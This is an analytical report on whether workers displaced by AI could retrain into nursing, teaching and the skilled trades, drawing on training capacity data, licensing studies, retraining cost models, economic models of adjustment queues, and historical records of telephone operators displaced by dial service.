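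Filling the vacant teaching posts in nursing schools would increase enrolment only modestly. A survey of 863 schools found 1,588 vacancies, or 7.2 percent of full-time posts, so filling them all would increase the number of teachers by about 8 percent. If enrolment in entry-level bachelor's programmes grew in proportion, schools could take about 22,000 more students on top of the current 283,000, which is only slightly more than the nearly 20,000 they added in the last year. Growing much faster would require new teaching posts and many more hospital placements, and hospitals that are short of nurses have fewer free to supervise students.

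The routes for people who already have another degree are smaller still. Accelerated bachelor's programmes had 17,029 graduates in AACN's 2025 survey, and entry-level master's programmes had another 4,786. If AI displaced a million graduates and one in twenty chose nursing, those 50,000 people would be more than twice the number who now graduate from the two routes combined each year.

Competition for the best apprenticeships is fiercer. On Long Island, an electricians' union received 884 applications for a class of 45 to 50, and nearly 500 of the applicants passed the aptitude test (LaborPress, *IBEW Local 25’s apprenticeship drives interest in electrical trades on Long Island*). In Ann Arbor, up to 1,200 people a year apply for 30 to 60 places (WNY Labor Today, *In Michigan, Electrical Apprenticeship ‘Demand Grows As Industry Expands’*, 2026). In San Francisco, only the first 1,000 applicants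 can take the test (San Francisco Department of Human Resources, *International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers Local 6 Apprenticeship Application Announcement*).

These are union programmes, which tend to pay well and attract many applicants. Non-union contractors may be easier to get into. According to Independent Electrical Contractors, which represents them, the number of non-union construction apprentices has grown by more than 60 percent since 2020, compared with roughly 20 percent for union apprentices. Training capacity in the trades can therefore grow. But apprentices are employees, and contractors take them on when they have enough work. A recession that put many office workers out of work would probably also reduce the number of apprenticeships.

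Registered construction programmes nationwide had about 250,000 apprentices in fiscal 2023 but produced only 40,000 to 45,000 qualified workers, according to an employers' estimate in Walls & Ceilings' *Government-Registered Apprenticeship Programs Not Meeting Construction Needs*. At that rate, they would take at least eleven years to train the 500,000 construction workers that Ford's Jim Farley says the country lacks, even if nobody retired. But many construction workers never do a registered apprenticeship, so the comparison exaggerates the problem for jobs such as hanging drywall and is fairer for electricians.

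Estimates of how many electricians the country needs also deserve some suspicion. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Natasha Sherwood said on behalf of electrical contractors that America needs about 80,000 "net new" electricians every year for a decade. That would more than double the trade, which now has about 757,000 electricians on payrolls. Like the 1.7 million yearly openings that Farley's coalition reports, the figure probably consists mostly of replacements.

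Teaching, by contrast, is limited more by vacancies than by training places. Companies that teach online can take thousands more trainees at little cost, and trainees on alternative routes don't need a student-teaching place before they are hired. They do need a mentor once they start teaching. In 2022 Texas officials recommended probation for the state's largest for-profit trainer, partly because it gave trainees too little mentoring. But even well-mentored trainees need a vacancy, and the number of teaching jobs depends mainly on pupil numbers and school budgets.

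### How many finish

*Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States*, by Srikanth, Baker and colleagues (2024), follows 335,212 construction apprentices who started between 2013 and 2023. By the end, 24.8 percent had completed, 40.1 percent had left early and 35.0 percent were still training. The final completion rate will be higher than 24.8 percent because some of those still training will finish. Among those whose apprenticeships had ended, 38 percent had completed. That figure is probably also too low, because apprentices can quit in the first month but can't complete for several years.

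A better measure is the completion rate among everyone who started in the same year. Social Finance's *Reaching One Million Active Apprentices Starts with Retention* finds that 46.8 percent of the Americans who began an apprenticeship in 2017, in any occupation, finished within six years. Climate Control News' *Trade completions rise except RAC* reports that 58.7 percent of trade apprentices who started in Australia in 2019 completed their training. A reasonable guess is therefore that about half of new apprentices will finish, and somewhat more of those training as electricians. Of the 16 or so trades that Srikanth and colleagues compare, only elevator constructors were significantly less likely to quit than electricians.

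Displaced office workers may leave apprenticeships at a different rate from the average. About a fifth of apprentices left in the first year, when pay is lowest. Apprentices over 55 had 7 percent higher odds of leaving than those under 25, other things being equal, but they made up less than 1 percent of all apprentices and had presumably chosen the work because they were fit for it. Women, who hold most clerical jobs, were only about 4 percent of apprentices and had 11 percent higher odds of leaving than men. The odds of leaving were 77 percent higher in non-union programmes, which are growing fastest, than in union ones.

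Some people who leave training carry on working in construction without the certificate, although they can't work independently in a trade that requires a licence. The federal database does not record why people leave.

Nursing students seem more likely to finish. The main accreditor of bachelor's programmes expects at least 70 percent of students to complete, and roughly nine in ten American-trained candidates pass the licensing exam at the first attempt. AACN counts 17,029 graduates and 29,421 enrolled students in accelerated nursing programmes, but many of those enrolled are not due to graduate yet, so the 42 percent gap is not a dropout rate. The US federal government counts the people enrolled in teacher training and the people who finish it, but does not track individuals from enrolment to completion. In England, around nine in ten postgraduate trainee teachers who reach the end of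 their course qualify.

### Which rules can be loosened

Teaching offers the best evidence because Texas loosened its entry rules. In 1999 the state opened teacher training to new kinds of provider, and in 2001 it stopped requiring programmes to include student teaching. Deneault and Riehl studied the effects using records on every public school teacher and pupil in the state. The number of people earning a first teaching certificate doubled from about 14,000 in 2000 to 28,000 in 2007. Relative to other states, the number completing teacher training rose by about 40 percent.

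Teachers from the for-profit programmes were slightly worse on average. Five years after starting, 60 percent were still teaching in Texas public schools, compared with 70 percent of traditionally trained teachers. Their pupils also made very slightly less progress in mathematics and English, by 0.01 to 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread). But schools had previously filled many vacancies with uncertified teachers, who were worse still. Their pupils' mathematics progress was up to 0.1 standard deviations lower, and fewer than 40 percent of them lasted five years. As certified teachers became easier to find, the uncertified share of first-year teachers fell from above 30 percent to about 4 percent by 2010.

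To find the net effect, Deneault and Riehl looked at what happened when an experienced teacher left a school. Schools that were close to the new programmes, or that taught grades the programmes' graduates favoured, could more easily hire one of those graduates as a replacement. Their pupils did no worse after the departure than pupils elsewhere. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate harm, but shorter and cheaper training does not seem to have hurt Texan children overall.

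Texas issued many more teaching certificates, but the number of employed teachers did not rise, as the new teachers mostly replaced uncertified ones. This is the most important finding for the absorption claim, because it means easier entry could help a displaced accountant get a teaching job without helping the economy absorb displaced workers in general.

Most of the newcomers did not resemble that accountant either. On every route, new teachers had earned less than $20,000 on average in the year before starting, so many had probably just left college or held poorly paid jobs. For them, a first-year salary above $45,000 was a large raise. Deneault and Riehl find no significant effect on average pay, while The Conversation's *Texas tried to fix its teacher shortage by lowering requirements* reports that salaries fell. The first result is more convincing because it comes from a comparison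 with other states, but neither shows what would happen if far more people applied.

The pandemic provided a second test. With exam centres closed in 2020, most states let people teach before passing the usual exams. As many as 100,000 new teachers may have started under the changed rules, though most would probably have become teachers anyway. Researchers at CALDER, a centre for education data, compared states that waived exams with states that didn't and found no clear increase in the supply of teachers (Schwartz, 2025, *What Happened When States Dropped Teacher Licensing Requirements?*). They could rule out only large effects. Dan Goldhaber, who directs the centre, notes that people seldom choose a career because of a temporary change in the rules.

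The quality of the teachers depended on who used the waivers. Michigan offered them mainly to students who had nearly finished a traditional teacher-training programme, and these teachers received performance ratings similar to those of other new teachers. New Jersey required 50 hours of training beforehand. Its temporary teachers were about as effective as other new teachers, although more of them quit after a year.

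Massachusetts went further and kept its emergency licence, which required only a bachelor's degree, until 2023. In the first group, 82 percent earned a proficient rating, in line with other new teachers. But 60 percent of the earliest applicants had already passed some of the tests, and a quarter had enrolled in teacher training. Later recruits had less preparation, and their pupils did worse. *Good Intentions, Worrisome Results* puts the shortfall in elementary mathematics at about the difference between a first-year teacher and one in the fifth or sixth year. Its publisher, the National Council on Teacher Quality, campaigns for strict licensing, but the figure comes from a CALDER study that Schwartz describes in similar terms.

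Displaced office workers would look more like the later recruits. FutureEd's *From the Field* notes that even in the first group, emergency teachers with no previous experience in the state's public schools tended to get lower ratings and weaker results, especially in English. The Learning Policy Institute likewise reports lower gains in English for pupils whose emergency teachers had neither experience nor preparation. Texas later allowed many districts to hire people with no certificate and no obligation to get one. Studies cited by Beach and colleagues found that pupils of uncertified teachers there lost between one and six months of learning. A sensible policy would require career changers to train but let them earn a salary while they do.

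Teachers on emergency licences can also lose their jobs when the licences expire. Of 1,327 holders surveyed in Massachusetts, 91 percent wanted to go on teaching in the state, K-12 Dive reports. Yet thousands faced losing their contracts when the licences began to expire. New Bedford alone declined to renew the contracts of about 180 teachers, mostly because of expiring licences, according to The New Bedford Light. A displaced office worker who became a teacher on an emergency licence could lose a second job within five years of losing the first.

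It is harder to see which nursing requirements states could safely waive. Nursing schools mainly struggle to find wards and supervisors, and abolishing an exam would not provide more of either. Cutting clinical hours would let each ward take more students, at some risk to patients. Some states require 4,000 hours for electricians and others require 8,000, which suggests that some could lower their requirement, though it would help to know first whether house fires are more common in the states that require fewer hours.

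### Licensing and changing occupation

Licensing slows movement between occupations generally. In *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity*, Kleiner and Xu (2020) find that licensed workers are 24 percent less likely to switch occupations than unlicensed ones. This alone is weak evidence of barriers to entry, because people who have spent years becoming nurses have good reason to remain nurses, and people who get licences may be less inclined to switch anyway. But the published version of the study, Kleiner and Xu (2025), also finds that licensing keeps people from entering occupations, whether or not they have a job.

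Kleiner and Xu explain that licensing is a higher barrier for people in work, because they must give up a salary to train. Losing an office job removes that obstacle, but also the income that would have paid for the course, so a laid-off clerk may be more willing to retrain than an employed colleague but less able to afford it. Licensing could account for almost 8 percent of the decline in Americans' monthly occupational switching over two decades, so they would still change occupation much less than they used to even if every licence were abolished.

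A licence can also tie people to a state. States issue most licences, and researchers writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, point out that getting a second one elsewhere can be expensive even for someone already qualified. Nurses largely avoid this problem because an agreement lets them practise in most states, but an electrician who trained in Ohio and wants to work in Oregon for higher pay may have more paperwork to do.

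The table sets out the main routes for someone who already has a degree in another subject. Times exclude any wait for a place.

| Route | Time to full qualification | Cost to the trainee | Pay while training | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing assistant | 75 hours or more, usually under three months | Free if a nursing home hires her first | Often paid | No national rate |
| Registered nurse, associate degree | 2 to 3 years | Community college fees | None, though part-time work is possible | Varies by college |
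| Registered nurse, accelerated degree | 1 to 2 years | About $22,000 to $72,000 in tuition | None | Accreditor expects at least 70% |
| Nurse, England | 2 to 3 years | About £9,500 a year, by loan | Grant of at least £5,000 a year for most | Varies by university |
| Teacher, American postgraduate course | 1 to 2 years | University tuition | Usually none | No national rate |
| Teacher, alternative route in Texas | A short course, then 1 year in post | About $5,000 | Full salary once hired | No national rate |
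| Teacher, English postgraduate course | 1 year, then 2 years' induction | About £9,500, by loan | Bursary of up to £29,000 in some subjects | About 90% of those who reach the end |
| Electrician or plumber | 4 to 5 years | Little or no tuition | 40 to 50% of the full rate at first, then rising | About half; higher for electricians |

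## Economic models of when a move pays and what happens when many move at once

Part of a worker's pay is for skills that only her occupation uses, which economists call occupation-specific human capital. A bank may pay a developer well because she has spent ten years learning how payment systems fail, but a hospital won't pay a nurse for knowing that. If AI makes the skill worthless, the developer loses that part of her income whether she retrains or not. Retraining is therefore worthwhile if it leaves her better off than the job she could get without it, even if she earns less than she used to.

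Economic models tend to use a single number for this loss. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) assumes that changing occupation permanently lowers a worker's productivity by 18 percent, a figure based on earlier estimates by the economists Kambourov and Manovskii. Individual losses can be much larger. A developer who goes from the median developer wage to the median help desk wage loses 54 percent of her pay.

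### When retraining pays for one person

Retraining is an investment, and economists judge it by its present value. Suppose a worker who will retire in *N* years could earn *F* a year in her fallback job and *D* a year in a new occupation. Training for the new occupation takes *T* years, costs *C* in fees and ends in a qualification with probability *p*.

A dollar next year is worth less to her than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 4 percent, which Beraja and Zorzi also use, a dollar a year for *n* years is worth *a*(*n*) = (1 − 1.04^−*n*) / 0.04 dollars now. Her expected gain from retraining is then:

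*p* × (*D* − *F*) × [*a*(*N*) − *a*(*T*)] − *F* × *a*(*T*) − *C*

In words, her expected gain is the extra pay from the end of training until retirement, multiplied by her chance of qualifying, minus the fees and the fallback pay she gives up while training. If she fails to qualify, she takes the fallback job, having lost the fees and the years she spent training.

Suppose a software developer and an administrative assistant, both 40, have lost their jobs and are considering nursing. The developer has a degree, so she can qualify in about two years for perhaps $50,000. The assistant has no degree and needs about three years at a community college, which might cost roughly $15,000. Assume that each has an 80 percent chance of qualifying, earns nothing while training, would earn the median nurse's salary of $97,550 once qualified, and retires at 67. Taxes are left out.

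| | Software developer | Administrative assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback job | Help desk, $61,900 | Customer service, $44,770 |
| Expected extra pay after training | $412,000 | $572,000 |
| Fallback pay given up | $117,000 | $124,000 |
| Fees | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Gain from retraining at 40 | $245,000 | $433,000 |
| Age from which retraining loses money | 58 | 60 |
| Same, if a new nurse's pay starts low | 52 | 57 |

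The last row matters because new nurses earn less than the median. The lowest-paid tenth earned under $66,030 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*. If pay starts there and takes ten years to reach the median, the developer's gain at 40 falls to about $144,000 and the assistant's to $336,000. This assumption is pessimistic, so the true cut-off for the developer is probably in her mid-fifties.

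Both results hold even if the chance of qualifying is much lower. At 40, and on the median nurse's pay, the developer breaks even if her chance is about 32 percent, and the assistant if hers is about 20 percent. The developer's result depends much more on her fallback job. The median computer programmer, who mainly writes code that others have designed, earns $100,390, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. If she can still get such a job, nursing would lose her money at any age. If even help desk jobs are gone and she has to fall back on customer service, nursing pays until she is 61.

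An older assistant might do better with a shorter course. Licensed practical nurses, who provide basic medical care, usually train for about a year and have a median pay of $64,400, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Assuming the same fees and chance of qualifying, an assistant who switched at 40 would gain about $183,000, much less than as a registered nurse. From age 59, the shorter course is the better choice.

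A gain of $433,000 looks too high. By the same formula, an administrative assistant who still has her job, at the median $48,310, would gain about $385,000, yet few of the millions of people in that position become nurses. Losing her job adds only about $48,000 to the assistant's gain, so if she had good reasons not to retrain before the layoff, she probably still has most of them. The layoff matters far more for the developer, because moving into nursing would not have made financial sense while she was earning $135,980.

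Some people dislike the work or know they would fail the chemistry course. The formula doesn't count that dislike, or how these people differ from those who now enrol. Others can't get a place, and many have no way to live for three years without pay. Retraining yields about 22 percent a year for the assistant and about 14 percent for the developer. The assistant's return is excellent if she has savings, but she would gain nothing if she had to live on a credit card at 22 percent interest.

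### What happens when many people retrain at once

The calculation for one person treats the nurse's wage and the length of training as fixed. If a million people make the same calculation and all decide to retrain, both can change.

Some models of AI and the economy avoid this problem. *GATE* (2025), a large model of AI automation from Epoch, assumes by default that workers move instantly from automated tasks to others. The alternative setting assumes that nobody moves, and *GATE* calls this the worst case. The absorption claim concerns the cases between these two settings.

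*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models what happens in between. Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires and the Inter-American Development Bank, keeps the total amount of automation fixed and varies only how fast it arrives.

In the model, AI eventually takes over 35 percent of work, and a tenth of that has already happened at the start. The share of this eventual adoption that has happened, *a*, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, growing at the rate κ*a*(1 − *a*), where κ is the speed of adoption. Growth is slow at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again at the end. Going from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years if κ is 0.30 and 4.4 years if κ is 1.

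Employers displace 31.5 percent of the workforce in both the slower and the faster transition. That would be about 49 million of the roughly 155 million employees the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts. Annual job losses peak at 2.6 percent of the workforce (about 4 million people) in the slower transition and 8.75 percent (nearly 14 million) in the faster one.

Displaced workers then join a queue for what Levy Yeyati calls adjustment, which covers retraining, job search and anything else that leads to a new job. The number who get through each year is:

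*M* = *Z*(1 − e^(−ρ*U*/*Z*))

*U* is the number of people in the queue. *Z* is capacity, the most people the system can handle in a year. He sets ρ, the rate at which people would finish without crowding, at 1.26 a year, so the average person would need 1/1.26, or about 0.8, years.

Suppose capacity is one million people a year and three million are in the queue. Then ρ*U*/*Z* is 3.78, and about 977,000 people finish in a year, nearly the maximum. Each person therefore finishes at a rate of about 0.33 a year, and if the queue stays at three million, the expected time to finish rises from 0.8 to 3.1 years. People spend most of that time waiting for training, which itself takes no longer than before.

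One more person joining that queue adds only about 0.03 completions a year, less than a tenth of the average, so almost all of her progress displaces someone else's. Levy Yeyati calculates that at the peak of the slower transition, an extra displaced worker loses the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings and costs other people in the queue another 1.29 years. The employer who lays her off pays for neither loss. If she were laid off five years later, the cost to others would be only 0.46 years, so postponing some layoffs would help even if none were cancelled.

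Workers who get through the queue also lower pay in the sector they join. That sector starts with 65 percent of the workforce. If *R* is the share of the workforce that has since moved in, the sector's wage relative to its starting level is [0.65 / (0.65 + *R*)]^(1/1.5). If 92 percent of displaced workers eventually move in, the formula gives a wage drop of about 22 percent.

A 22 percent fall would bring the median nurse's pay to about $76,300. If the developer's fallback pay stayed the same, her gain would drop from $245,000 to about zero, while the assistant would still gain about $203,000. However, Levy Yeyati's model uses one wage for the whole destination sector. Nursing schools already reject qualified applicants, so nurses' pay would probably be among the last to fall. Newcomers would crowd into jobs that need no licence, and care assistants' wages would fall first.

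### Leaving the labour force

Displaced workers in the model can also leave the labour force. On average every three or four years, a person in the queue gets a chance to leave with some support, such as disability benefit or early retirement. She takes it if it is worth more to her than staying. A longer queue or a lower wage at the end of it makes staying less attractive.

Levy Yeyati estimates from a January 2024 survey of displaced American workers that about 4 percent of those aged 20 to 34 had left the labour force, 6 percent of those aged 35 to 54 and 18 percent of those aged 55 to 67, for an average of 8.0 percent. He adjusts the model so that the slower transition produces the same 8.0 percent. To judge how strongly people respond to the value of staying in the labour force, he uses evidence from the years around the 2008 recession, when unemployed people whose benefits lasted longer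 were slightly less likely to stop looking for work.

In the faster transition, the share who leave permanently rises to 26.0 percent. Out of 49 million displaced workers, almost 13 million would leave instead of about 4 million, even though the amount of automation is the same in the end.

Only the 26.0 percent is a result, because the model is built to reproduce the 8.0 percent. Even in a slow transition, employers displace almost a third of the workforce, and there is no strong reason to think this would drive out as small a share as ordinary layoffs did in the early 2020s. Levy Yeyati also applies a single exit rule to everyone, although older workers would presumably leave more often than younger ones, as they do now.

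Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. He finds that full adoption would have to raise labour productivity by a further 7.2 percent for the faster transition to be worth its costs, if time outside work is valued at 58 percent of the lost earnings. If only market output counts, the figure is 12.0 percent. He compares these thresholds with estimated gains of about 4 to 9 percent, a range based on 2024 OECD estimates. AI has become far more capable since then, so the gain could be well above that range and justify the faster path for society as a whole. The extra 9 million people who left the labour force might not share in that gain.

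### How much depends on the assumed capacity

Nobody has measured the capacity *Z*, and Levy Yeyati calls this the study's main empirical limitation. He sets *Z* equal to the peak number of layoffs in the slower transition, 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, and then tries other values. With half that capacity, 24.4 percent of displaced workers leave even in the slower transition, and 45.3 percent leave in the faster one. Halving the assumed capacity therefore has about as large an effect as more than tripling the speed of the transition.

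Levy Yeyati's assumed rate of 2.6 percent a year amounts to about 4 million successful moves. Beraja and Zorzi put the share of American workers who change occupation each year at 10 percent around 1980 and, in an alternative version, at 7.2 percent to reflect a later decline. These figures suggest the economy can handle much more movement than Levy Yeyati assumes. But many of those workers are swapping places, as when one person leaves sales for insurance and another does the reverse, which is easier than moving millions of people permanently out of office work.

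Four million a year is far too optimistic for nursing and the skilled trades alone, because nursing programmes for people with another degree and registered construction apprenticeships together produce fewer than 70,000 qualified workers a year. Federal job-training programmes trained only 37,119 displaced workers in the 2024 programme year, by Levy Yeyati's count. Most of the 4 million would have to find jobs that require little training, in the destination occupations or elsewhere.

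The finishing rate of 1.26 a year is also too high for the better destinations. It comes from about 90,000 training records in the federal programme, and measures how quickly displaced workers completed a course and had a job some months later. Many of those courses are short, whereas nursing takes two or three years and an apprenticeship four or five. If the average course takes two and a half years, the finishing rate ρ falls to 0.4, and the expected time in a queue of three years' capacity becomes 4.3 years. For a developer of 50, that would take a quarter of her remaining career.

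When Levy Yeyati also lets capacity grow by 5 percent a year, the productivity gain needed to justify the faster transition falls only from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. The drop is small because most of the layoffs in the faster transition come within about five years, before many places have been added. Building capacity beforehand would help more, since doubling it from the start lowers the threshold to 3.4 percent.

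Some of the model's simplifications make the transition look worse than it would be. Displaced workers earn nothing while they wait, and any job they find, including driving for Uber, counts as getting through the queue. In practice, a developer could work at a help desk until a nursing place came up. Levy Yeyati also leaves out people who would have retired anyway. If working life lasts 50 years, as Beraja and Zorzi assume, about 2 percent of workers retire each year. In jobs that make up 35 percent of the workforce, that is 0.7 percent of all workers, enough to replace about a quarter of the layoffs at the slower peak but less than a tenth at the faster one.

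However, his queue also leaves out the young people who compete for the same places, and more of them would apply if office careers looked hopeless.

### When displaced workers cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi also conclude that automation can happen too fast, but in their model the cause is that displaced workers cannot borrow, rather than a queue for training places. A worker whose occupation is automated expects her income to recover once she has moved to another. Because she can't borrow against that later income, a dollar in the first few years is worth much more to her than a dollar later. Firms ignore this when deciding when to automate. They compare present and future profits at the market interest rate, so they automate too early, when lost wages hurt workers most.

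Beraja and Zorzi model the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. In their model, pay in those jobs gradually falls about 36 percent behind pay in other occupations, and the gap takes 15 years to reach half its final size. Without intervention, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years, but they find that 22 years would be better. A government could slow automation to that pace with a tax on investment in it that starts at about 5 percent, peaks at around 7 percent and falls to zero by about year 25.

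The benefit is modest. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19 percent, and the overall gain is 0.20 percent. Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put the overall gain at 4 percent in an earlier draft. Both versions recommend slowing automation, but the estimate fell so much between them that policy arguments should not rely heavily on it.

They also calculate that helping displaced workers equally with money would cost about $19,000 per worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition.

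The borrowing problem would probably be worse for someone entering nursing. Workers who change occupation in the model are out of work for less than four months on average, while even the accelerated nursing route usually means a year or more without pay. Beraja and Zorzi also report that slowing automation helps more when the pay gap opens faster than it did after 1980, as it might with AI. Loans or grants for living costs would solve much of the borrowing problem, but they wouldn't shorten Levy Yeyati's queue and might lengthen it, since more people could afford to apply.

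*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) looks at a related reason why firms automate too much. In its model, displaced workers recover a share, η, of their lost wages through new jobs, benefits or other income. The smaller η is, the further firms automate beyond what would be best for everyone. At median pay, η would be 0.46 for a developer who moves to a help desk, 0.72 for a developer who becomes a nurse, and about 2 for an administrative assistant who becomes a nurse. When η exceeds 1 on average, automation raises total wages. Past transitions often led to better-paid work eventually, but the people displaced have consistently recovered less than they lost.

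### When new arrivals need not lower wages

Levy Yeyati's model and Beraja and Zorzi's differ on what happens to pay in the occupations that displaced workers enter. In Levy Yeyati's model, pay falls as workers arrive, because automation elsewhere does not increase demand for the work they do there. In Beraja and Zorzi's, pay in the occupations that escape automation rises even as workers move into them, because the model treats automated and non-automated work as complements, meaning that more output from one makes the other more valuable. For example, a hospital that can process insurance claims for almost nothing can treat more patients, and needs more nurses to do it.

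A small example based on one of their formulas shows when each could be right. Suppose an economy has 100 office workers, each producing one unit of office services, and 100 care workers. AI arrives, and 50 of the office workers lose their jobs and move into care. With the degree of complementarity that Beraja and Zorzi assume, and ignoring the 18 percent productivity loss, care workers' pay depends on how much the AI produces:

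| Office services produced by AI | Total office services | Care workers | Change in care workers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 150 | −20% |
| 100 | 150 | 150 | None |
| 200 | 250 | 150 | +32% |

If AI replaces the 50 workers without adding output, care workers' pay falls. Their pay rises only if the output of office services grows by a larger percentage than the number of care workers. For that, AI has to be very productive, not just slightly cheaper than the clerks it replaces. Levy Yeyati's figures are close to the top row. In them, 35 percent of work is automated, while the OECD-based estimates of the productivity gain stay below 10 percent. If AI can do a third of all work, that gain seems much too low, and care workers' pay could do better than he expects.

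Extra output also has to turn into extra spending on care and teaching. Imas expects it to, because people spend more on human services as they grow richer. If 92 percent of displaced workers enter the destination sector, its workforce grows by about 45 percent, so demand for its labour at the old wage must grow by as much to prevent a fall in pay. That is about 2.5 percent a year over 14.6 years, or more than 8 percent a year over 4.4 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that nursing jobs would grow by only 5 percent in total from 2024 to 2034, though it did not assume mass displacement from offices.

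### Baumol's cost disease

Teachers' pay has risen over the long run even though a teacher can't teach many more children than a century ago. The economist William Baumol explained such cases in the 1960s with the example of a string quartet, which needs as many players and minutes as it did in Mozart's time. Musicians still earn far more than they did then, because factories could pay higher wages as they became more productive, and orchestras had to pay more too or lose their musicians. The cost of a concert therefore rises relative to the cost of manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

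People often cite Baumol's cost disease to argue that AI will raise pay in care and teaching. The effect depends on workers in those fields being able to get better-paid jobs elsewhere. If AI makes accountants more productive and firms still want to hire them, schools will have to pay more to keep teachers who could become accountants. But if AI replaces accountants, teachers lose that option, and the displaced accountants apply for teaching jobs too. The effect is therefore weakest when AI displaces knowledge workers, which is the situation the absorption claim is about.

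Workers also have to be able to move. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy with a private sector and publicly funded services, in which workers move freely between the two and all earn the same wage. Any rise in private pay therefore automatically raises the pay of teachers and nurses. In practice, the need for licences and training places restricts movement between occupations, so a pay rise or cut in one may take years to affect pay in another.

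That model also generally assumes that AI automates private work at least as much as public services. If AI tutors replaced much of teaching while office work was shrinking, the extra income might be spent on software subscriptions instead of teachers' salaries. Physical care such as bathing an elderly patient seems less likely to be automated for now.

Pay in schools and home care depends on public budgets, so when people get richer, it rises only if governments collect and spend part of the gain. Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits. If AI shifts income from employees to shareholders, tax revenue could grow more slowly than the economy just when displaced workers need benefits and training.

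### New tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Machines take over some tasks, which reduces the demand for labour. They also lower costs, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. Over time people also invent new tasks, in which human workers at first have an advantage. Wages and employment depend on whether lower costs and new tasks make up for the tasks lost to machines.

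New tasks could help the destination occupations directly. A nurse might use AI monitoring to supervise twenty patients at home, and a technician might maintain a data centre's cooling system. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites data centres and energy infrastructure as sources of skilled jobs that can pay more than the jobs AI eliminates. For pay in care and teaching to rise this way, the new tasks must appear in those occupations, need human skill, and come quickly enough to employ the people arriving. Building data centres raises teachers' pay only if it draws people out of teaching.

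Many new tasks will probably appear in office work, as they did after earlier waves of computing. A laid-off developer might find work checking what AI agents have built. If that paid $100,000, it would become her fallback job, and she would lose money by retraining as a nurse. The new work would be good for her, but it wouldn't help hospitals fill their nursing vacancies.

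## Records that follow workers after their occupation was automated

Economists building models have to assume how much people lose when their occupation shrinks. Two studies measured these losses by following individual workers for a decade or more. One traced American telephone operators through the 1920s and 1930s, and the other followed Swedes in many occupations from 1986 to 2013. In both, average losses were much smaller than those after a mass layoff.

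### Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

In 1920 operators connected almost every American telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 2 percent of working women were operators, most of them white, American-born and aged 25 or under. AT&T, which dominated the industry and was the country's largest employer, then began installing machinery that let customers dial local calls themselves.

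In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) measured the effects of replacing telephone operators with dial service by comparing cities that switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the switches from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles, and concentrated on 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. AT&T seems to have automated because switchboards couldn't cope with growing networks, rather than because of local labour conditions, so it is reasonable to compare cities that switched with similar ones that had not.

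After a switch to dial service, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Engineers needed two or three years to prepare, but the changeover took minutes. Nationally, AT&T's system was 60 percent dial after about 20 years and did not finish converting until 1978. An operator could therefore suddenly lose her job even though the occupation took decades to shrink.

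Historians usually follow people from one census to the next by name, which fails for women who changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross instead traced operators through FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages. They found about 27,000 operators, or 17 percent of those they looked for, and weighted the results to make them representative. They compared each operator with working women from the same neighbourhood who were similar in age, marital status and background.

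Most telephone operators would have left the job within ten years even without automation. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, and many women stopped paid work after marrying. In cities without dial service, operators were about 24 percentage points more likely than their matched neighbours to be working as operators a decade later. A switch to dial reduced that gap by 8 points and made operators about 4 points less likely to be working at all.

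Women over 25 lost the most. They were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely to still be operators and about 7 points less likely to have any job. By a rough calculation, half of the older women who lost switchboard jobs to dial were not working ten years later. A few may have married instead, since older single operators were somewhat more likely to marry after a switch to dial, though that estimate is imprecise. The effects on younger women's employment were smaller and less certain.

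Among operators who were still working, a city's switch to dial made a change of occupation or industry 11 percentage points more likely. They moved into occupations that paid about 5 percent less. In cities without dial, current and former operators worked in occupations that paid about 8 percent more than those of their neighbours, so automation removed more than two thirds of that advantage.

The 5 percent probably understates what they lost. The census did not ask about income until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each woman the median earnings of all women in her occupation. A senior operator who became a junior typist would show little or no loss by this measure, even if her own pay fell a lot. The estimates also average over everyone who was an operator on census day, including women who left before the machines arrived.

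In a small survey of 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities, the federal Women's Bureau found that 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had jobs in other industries. Ten of the 33 worked in shops, eight in clerical jobs, seven on private switchboards and four in factories. The other four were waitresses, nurses or beauticians, so very few went into nursing, and the survey did not find a move into teaching. Many of the women had been unemployed in between and were earning less than before.

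### What the next generation did instead

Young women who entered the labour market after a city switched to dial did much better than the incumbent operators. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in these young women's employment rate, because other occupations grew as operating shrank. The table gives the percentage-point change in each occupation's share of employed young women after the switch.

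| Occupation | Ages 16 to 25 | Ages 16 to 20 | Ages 21 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant worker | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Office machine operator | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Shop assistant | +0.08 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
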